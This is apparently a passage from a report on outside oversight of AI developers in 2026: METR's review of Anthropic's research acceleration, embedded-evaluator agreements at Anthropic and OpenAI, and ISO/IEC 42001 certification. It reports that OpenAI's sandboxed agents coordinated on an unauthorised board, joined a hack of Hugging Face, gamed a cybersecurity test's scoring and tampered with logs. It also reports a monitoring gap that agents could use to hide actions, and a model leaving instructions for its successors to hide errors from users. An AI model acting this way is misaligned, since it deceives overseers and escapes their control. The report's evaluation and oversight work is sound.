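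METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The figures included unreleased models, which outsiders could not have measured.

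On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but METR, in a criticism that required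 access to the private report, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about.

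His argument has some merit, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help anyone trying to do it. However, the May review, which was published without redactions, drew mainly on a survey and some correspondence. The November assessment had far better evidence, but the public saw much less of it. Giving auditors more access may therefore make outsiders more dependent on the auditors' word.

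### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in a separate sandbox meant to isolate it. About 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined a several-day hack of Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigators' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

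Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who joined them as a contractor (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI. The company had at first allowed two and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as unpaid work. The investigators looked at events from 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than the week OpenAI had defined as the incident. They reported that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

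The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, far too many for the three investigators to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described these AI agents as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers, and Greenblatt later wrote that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Claims about what most of the agents under investigation were trying to do depend heavily on this AI analysis, whereas a person can confirm that agents discussed a cheat by reading the messages in which they did so.

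The investigation also established more about what the agents did than about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a study of causes would require investigators to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Such a study would take much longer than six days, and OpenAI could refuse to allow it. An American airline cannot refuse an investigation after a crash, because the National Transportation Safety Board does not need its permission.

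### What the developers changed

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a finding that led to a change in practice. The investigators found weaknesses in its monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed them. How much credit the investigators deserve is uncertain, because OpenAI was conducting its own investigation at the same time and might have made the same fixes anyway. The fixes also may not be enough. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

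METR's early reviews mainly changed documents. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it, and METR reviewed both versions. After the more critical review of the R&D section, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey by disclosing that one employee had never directly answered the question and that the software improvements were "modest". Because it expected these corrections, METR dropped two objections from an updated review. The corrections would make the report more accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence, and METR's other objections stood.

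It is harder to tell whether METR prompted the estimate of acceleration in the August risk report. METR had asked Anthropic to consider acceleration short of full automation and to report earlier signs of it. METR may have influenced the report, since it had sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements in March. But Anthropic was already monitoring how fast its models were improving, and its policy already included dramatic acceleration in the threshold.

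The most consequential finding was that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. When METR published it, the only result had been a promise from McCandlish that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Cotra, who had read METR's report and the policy, thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time Anthropic published it.

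If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, its policy requires outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on that model. If it keeps to a lower estimate of the acceleration or revises the threshold again, its next review will be voluntary unless the Trust asks for one.

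## Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR has usually reviewed one report or investigated one incident for a developer. Embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months and get some of the access employees have. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in evaluators on these terms, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies have since signed agreements that differ from the promises and from each other.

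### The promises of September

Amodei made his pledge in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, Boise State Public Radio reported. That phrase is vague because employees' access depends on their jobs. Anthropic was more specific, saying its evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

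An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum set out more precise criteria on 18 September. Its five conditions for credible embedded evaluation cover independence, access, transparency, range of expertise and protection from retaliation. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

To count as independent, an evaluator should have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings. No frontier company should own or govern it, or have other significant business with it. It should have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments inside the company. It should also be able to have candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. The only exception to this access is sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

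The transparency condition covers methods, findings, evidence and the terms of the work. A company could still redact material to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, but only within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Protection from retaliation includes protection from lawsuits over unflattering conclusions.

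Some signatories would benefit if companies agreed. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, and their organisations do this work. But the conditions also restrict evaluators, because one that does other substantial business with a developer could not embed there. The allowance for intellectual property is a weak point, since developers regard much of the evidence about risk as a trade secret.

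None of the five conditions concerns what a company does with the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Apollo proposed that developers make specific safety claims, which embedded evaluators would try to verify or disprove in public reports.

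### Six people from METR

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluator, Reuters reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The highest tier adds employee-level access, with similar rights to publish. METR was the only evaluator in that tier when Anthropic announced the scheme on 15 October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

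SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR's six staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which is close to what the letter's signatories wanted. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the underlying networks). Excluding architecture is more serious than excluding customer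 data, which the signatories had accepted, or legal advice, which few companies would show outsiders.

Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Some of these details could matter a great deal, because researchers often look for unintended plans by reading a model's chain of thought, and a change in architecture could move part of the reasoning out of readable text. An evaluator who didn't know about the change might put too much trust in a chain of thought that shows no such plans.

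Anthropic has no veto over METR's assessments and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly call a redaction excessive without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than in METR's May review, when Anthropic could have blocked publication.

The terms also seem to have improved during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the matter then said that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, although Anthropic may have been ready to concede these points anyway.

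The METR team works in isolation even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. This protects the company's secrets, but it also prevents the team's six members from asking those colleagues to check a conclusion against the evidence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report. The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping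 up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to enlarge the team as its models become more capable.

Krell is right about an audit of the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues expect to take several years at their third assurance level. Answering a narrower question takes far fewer people. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research took fewer than three full-time staff, so a team of six could answer several questions of that size in a year. But readers may mistake answers to a few questions for approval of everything else.

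### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day the Forum published its letter. The work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will include red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to expose its flaws. AFP reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

Tom's Guide reported that the two companies also run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A harsh report from Faculty could make work harder for Accenture's own consultants.

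Accenture appears to fail the letter's test of independence because of this other business. Anthropic's fee alone would not disqualify it, since the signatories object only to payment that depends on the findings. They didn't define "significant" business, but a joint group between two large companies is hard to call minor. Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, also raise a difficulty because, in Clubic's summary, they say an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on any single client, but the people doing the evaluations might depend on Anthropic if it became Faculty's main client.

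Anthropic justifies paying Accenture on the grounds that the work is important and urgent, and acknowledges that the industry has not settled standards for access, reporting and funding. Accenture also has a reputation to protect, because other clients would have reason to doubt its advice if it approved a model that later caused serious harm. That incentive is weaker when outsiders can't see what Faculty examined. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

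METR has different conflicts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from the companies' executives either, and it is using its own funds for the work at Anthropic. Two evaluators with different conflicts are more useful than two with the same one, provided both can publish, because if METR found a fault that Faculty had missed, outsiders would have a reason to ask why.

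### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It says it will give assessors the access each evaluation needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). Anthropic instead gave METR an employee's access, with certain categories removed. OpenAI's approach can work well when evaluators know what to look for, but it makes unexpected discoveries less likely because evaluators see little beyond what their question requires.

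Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's published terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo had not given a start date when it announced the project. The researchers will study subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that developers use to align and control it or its successors. In one worrying example published by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave its future versions instructions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

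Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims closely follow a list in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which appeared six weeks before the agreement. The evaluator therefore largely wrote the criteria, which is unusual because developers tend to supply their own. The last claim is slightly weaker than Apollo's version. Apollo wanted developers to be able to say that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but the agreement says only "detectable". A monitor that covered only half of internal use could show that such reasoning was detectable without catching all of it. OpenAI also wants Apollo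 to assess whether its safeguards would detect subversion, so the new wording may not be meant to weaken the claim.

The claims are specific enough for Apollo to disprove. Cotra had found companies' public claims about loss of control too general to verify, but a single recorded attempt at subversion would disprove the claim about internal use. Confirming that claim is much harder because Apollo will examine only certain models and periods, so it could miss attempts by other models or at other times.

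OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and datasets, results from training runs and the ability to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will find this promise hard to check, since it would usually need to see the withheld material to know whether the stated reason was the real one.

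According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo believes that a truly independent evaluation requires the same access an employee has, including to data, logs and documents that a developer might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to find out whether developers trained the model to do well on that test.

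Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publicly describe the terms and limits of the engagement, which Apollo regards as essential. This right partly makes up for the limited access, because readers who learn that Apollo asked for a record and didn't get it can give the conclusion less weight.

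METR's agreement gives it more control over the investigation. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, monitoring records, and records of what the model did in training and tests. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

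In October, METR had proposed that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The footnote is useful, but the announcement refers only to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", so readers can't tell exactly which parts of its proposal METR gave up.

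Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer.

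The ban on publishing results about internal-only models means that Transluce's report will leave out some of the models that outsiders know least about.

The published terms compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR: roughly that of internal risk assessment teams, without customer data, privileged information or model architecture. Others: more limited | Apollo: agreed claims, models, periods and staff. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected internal tests |
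| Duration | METR: under way since October 2026. Accenture: investment planned over five years | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | METR: uses its own funds. Accenture: Anthropic pays | METR and Transluce: no fee. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | METR: needs no approval. SecureBio: needs approval | Apollo: two public reports. Transluce: a report under its own editorial control, without results on internal-only models. Goodfire: findings as the work progresses |
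| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo and Transluce can disclose the effect on their conclusions |
| Conflicts | METR's team works apart from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic | Apollo recuses staff with a financial interest in the company. OpenAI screens Transluce's team. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 |

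METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the letter's conditions. OpenAI has a better range of evaluators, with agreements with four organisations that examine different parts of the problem. Neither company has fully met the condition on access. Apollo Research excludes individuals from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated, but such a rule could not resolve Accenture's conflict of interest, which involves the whole firm.

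### What employees can tell an evaluator

OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Von Arx, who had objected to such limits, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. A real employee, she said, doesn't need permission to discuss the company's work with a colleague.

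Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI says it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for confirming logs and, if it finds them, report the failure, subject to any redactions. If the logs fall outside the agreed period and OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report that refusal but not the engineer's account. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be mistaken and publishing a rumour could do unfair damage. But it also gives OpenAI some control over whether the public hears the account, and a report could address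 the same risk by labelling the account as unconfirmed.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee and are not hired for a specific job.

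OpenAI's statement to NPR defended the new programme and its plans to expand it. Boise State Public Radio's report includes no explanation from the company for the dismissals, and the former employees' account, as reported there, does not show that OpenAI dismissed them for helping evaluators. Still, other employees who saw a colleague work closely with outside investigators and later lose his job may decide to answer only the questions they are asked, whatever the cause of the dismissal.

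Private interviews would help, and METR has asked developers to allow them. If OpenAI chooses which employees are interviewed and knows who met whom, it may be able to work out who disclosed a fault even when the report names nobody. Anthropic has encouraged employees to speak freely, which is a better starting point, but they will judge that encouragement by how the company treats the first person whose candour embarrasses it.

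### Early findings and other developers

According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish of Anthropic said that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a project that began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

OpenAI had also tried giving outside evaluators close access before Altman made his promise. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, that OpenAI staff escorted them on site, and that the devices they used never left the premises.

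METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

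The November agreements are better on that last point, since Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affect their conclusions. This change supports OpenAI's claim that its arrangements will deepen with experience. The pilot also reportedly changed practice, but SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger evidence of such a change because SecureBio tested the corrected model. An agreement that brought evaluators back to check the fixes would address this weakness.

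NPR reported that Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, also signed the White House Accord. A company could keep its promise of an external auditor by hiring a firm that never works on its premises. However, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites public statements by Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, among the calls for embedded evaluators. Google and Meta also took part in METR's risk assessment earlier in the year, so they have some experience of giving outsiders confidential evidence.

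Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can compare the two companies, which few others can do, but if its methods miss a type of problem, both assessments could be affected.

### Reasons for starting small

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable and nobody forced the company to hold them. But he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the pledge, which is stronger. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be abandoning the pledge, but he hopes the pilot will be a step towards fulfilling it.

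OpenAI's agreements were voluntary in the sense that no law required them, but the company was under heavy political pressure after the Hugging Face incident. The announcement came shortly after California sued OpenAI over that incident and dozens of others that the state's attorney general described as showing a loss of control, according to ITPro.

Mother Jones is more critical. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. It also objects to calling the assessments collaborations. The magazine's parent company, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The article discloses the lawsuit, and its main evidence is the published terms, which readers can check. Different terms are less suspicious than the article suggests,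 because an assessor studying the inside of a model needs different material from one studying how managers respond to alerts.

OpenAI says it is beginning with limited projects because standards are lacking and because it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for testing safety claims. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Apollo, which accepted much less access than it wants, called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

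These are good reasons to begin with a narrow question, but they don't justify every restriction. OpenAI could limit Apollo to one set of models and still let it speak privately to anyone who knows about them. Pre-approval does little to prevent leaks of code or model weights, because Apollo receives its technical material through other channels. The newness of embedding is a weaker excuse in METR's case, because METR researchers had already worked inside OpenAI twice that summer and Anthropic had shown in October that it could give METR much broader access.

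## Management-system certificates, from ISO 9001 to ISO/IEC 42001

Corporate buyers often ask their suppliers for a certificate. The most common kind covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities it uses to run part of its business. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body, published ISO 9001 for quality management in 1987 and ISO 14001 for environmental management in 1996. In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise certification to this standard to customers. The older standards have existed long enough for researchers to measure what certified companies did differently.

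### What the certificate attests

A management-system standard requires a company to set objectives, assess risks, assign responsibilities, keep records, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. It mostly leaves the company to decide how good the results must be. ISO 9001 does require a company to establish what its customers and the law demand, but the certifier examines how the company operates and does not test its products. At a life-jacket manufacturer, for example, the certifier would examine how the company runs its factory, but would not test whether the jackets float.

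ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA writes that the certificate confirms a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company with excellent documentation can still deploy a biased hiring model, and an audit of its management system won't catch the bias. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems, so he gains if customers want more than a certificate, but his description of the standard is accurate.

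### From scope statement to surveillance visit

A company starts by writing a scope statement that lists the products, sites and activities its management system covers. It then assesses the risks of the AI systems in scope and their possible effects on individuals and society. Next it writes a "statement of applicability", which lists which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it uses and justifies leaving out any others. Under one of these controls, the company defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems, choosing both the tests and the criteria for passing them.

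The company also picks and pays the certifier, which audits in two stages. In Stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In Stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures. An online guide to the standard, *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), describes the statement of applicability as the main document at Stage 2, where auditors also review the company's internal audits and impact assessments.

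Auditors record any departure from the standard as a nonconformity. Suppose a company's procedure requires an impact assessment before every release. If the auditors sample twenty releases and find one without an assessment, they will probably call the nonconformity minor. If nobody has written an assessment for a year, the nonconformity is major, because that part of the system doesn't work. The certifier can issue a certificate only after verifying that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, an acceptable plan to correct them is enough.

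A certificate lasts three years, and the certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a year. These visits are shorter than the first audit. According to the same guide, they always cover the company's internal checks and corrective actions, and auditors pay special attention to AI systems the company has added since Stage 2. An AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit.

A company can fail a certification audit, but it can usually do more work and try again. Customers see the certificate but rarely the nonconformities, so a company that barely passed looks the same as one that passed easily. To pass, a company mainly spends money on writing procedures and following them. For a developer with dangerous models, this may cost far less than better safeguards, so the certificate is a weak signal of safety.

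Outsiders can infer little from an easy pass, as IBM's certificate shows. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the company completed the process in under three months with no nonconformities, and they treat this as proof of mature governance. They may be right, since IBM has long experience of such audits, but a lenient audit would have produced the same result. The announcement omits how many records the auditors sampled and which tests they looked at. It quotes the chief executive of Schellman, the certifier, calling her team "proud to be IBM's partner". Schellman has a committee to protect its impartiality, and its *ISO Business Policy* states that the firm is always independent of its clients "in fact and appearance", but praising a client in the client's own marketing does not help it appear independent.

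### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Certifiers for any management-system standard must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which among other things forbids them to consult on a system they certify and forbids auditors to make the final decision on their own audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology.

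The accreditation body then tests the certifier against both. A reviewer using the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's accreditor, NABCB, confirms, for example, that the certifier has a legally enforceable agreement with each client covering every site in scope, and that it retains authority over its own certification decisions. In January 2026, Britain's national accreditor approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) as the first certifier under the British scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

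BSI had argued that the market needed such rules. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports that BSI's digital director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It also reports BSI's claim that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that many of them also develop AI. BSI sells certification, so stricter entry rules suit it commercially. The rules also address a real problem, because a certifier that knows nothing about machine learning cannot tell a serious impact assessment from boilerplate.

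ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It makes two certifiers more likely to reach the same verdict on one company, but that verdict still covers only what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The early certificates predate these rules. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, months before ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006.

### What the developers' certificates cover

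Developers often list ISO/IEC 42001 next to SOC 2, which comes from the American accounting profession. In SOC 2, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls in up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses which others to include. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period. SOC 2 produces an auditor's report, not a certificate. The report describes the tests and lists the exceptions the auditor found, so it is more informative than a certificate for those allowed to read it, usually customers.

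The table gives each company's publicly stated scope, except for Google's, which comes from CEPA. Microsoft and IBM are there for comparison.

| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Certificate from Schellman, announced in January 2025 for "our AI management system"; listed among the credentials of its commercial products | Type I and Type II, listed for commercial products |
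| OpenAI | A management system covering consumer and business products and models, in the roles of AI producer and AI provider | Type II for July 2025 to June 2026, covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy |
| Google | Certificate for parts of its AI operations | |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, on the page for those services | |
| IBM | Granite language models | |

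OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page states the broadest scope. It covers models as well as products and uses the term "producer", which in ISO's vocabulary means a company that develops AI systems, not one that only sells access to someone else's model. The page is less clear about the certificate. It says OpenAI "maintains" certifications to two security and privacy standards, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it says only that the company maintains a management system, although a badge below reads "ISO 42001 Certified". OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where customers collect compliance documents, lists four ISO standards to which the company's products are certified, but not 42001. The portal may be out of date, since CEPA counts OpenAI among the certified companies.

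Anthropic (2025) described its certificate in much broader terms. It called the certificate independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", listed rigorous testing among the framework's elements, and hoped the certificate would further assure the public of its commitment to AI safety. It did not quote the certificate's scope in the announcement, and referred readers to its Trust Center for the certificate itself. Its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register of such credentials, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives no scope either. On its help pages, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 in an article about Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer products elsewhere.

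Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* first describes the certification as a "pivotal achievement" for the company's dedication to responsible AI, and names the two Copilot services in scope further down the page. Microsoft tells customers who want their own certificate to hire an assessor for their own controls. It also lets customers look up its certificate and audit report, so a careful buyer can find out exactly what the auditors covered. Someone who reads only the first screen will probably think the audit covered the whole company.

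A scope statement can thus lead to symbolic compliance. A company certifies one low-risk product, meets all the auditors' requirements for it, and displays a badge that readers associate with the whole company. Nobody has lied, and the company fully carries out its policy within the certified scope. Companies also have innocent reasons to start small, since a first audit is expensive and customers care only about what they buy. Readers can distinguish a innocent small start from symbolic compliance by checking whether later audits extend the scope to riskier activities or leave it unchanged.

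### Training, internal models and dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's stated scope probably covers model training, at least for the models behind its products, because a producer's management system has to cover how the producer develops its models. It is less likely to cover a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Whether Anthropic's certificate covers training depends on its wording, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't reproduce.

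SOC 2 is further from model training. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a document from a reseller to American government agencies, describes Anthropic's SOC 2 assessment as covering the production environment, which processes customers' requests. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) marks which of three audit programmes covers each of eight business products, from ChatGPT Enterprise to the coding assistant Codex, but doesn't list research systems. OpenAI's SOC 2 report also omits processing integrity, the only SOC 2 category concerned with whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category dates from a time when the same input reliably gave the same output, so it would be a poor test of a chatbot.

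OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report could be entirely accurate and still contain no information about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test rather than serving customers, so the failure happened in a different part of the company from the one the report covers. It also happened mostly after the report's twelve-month period ended on 30 June.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers dangerous capabilities only indirectly. It requires a company to consider the consequences of its AI systems for society, and a developer could hardly do that seriously without considering biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the standard doesn't list capabilities to test, define a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, or set minimum safeguards. An auditor can check that the company ran the tests its own procedure requires, but judging the quality of those tests takes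 specialists such as those at SecureBio.

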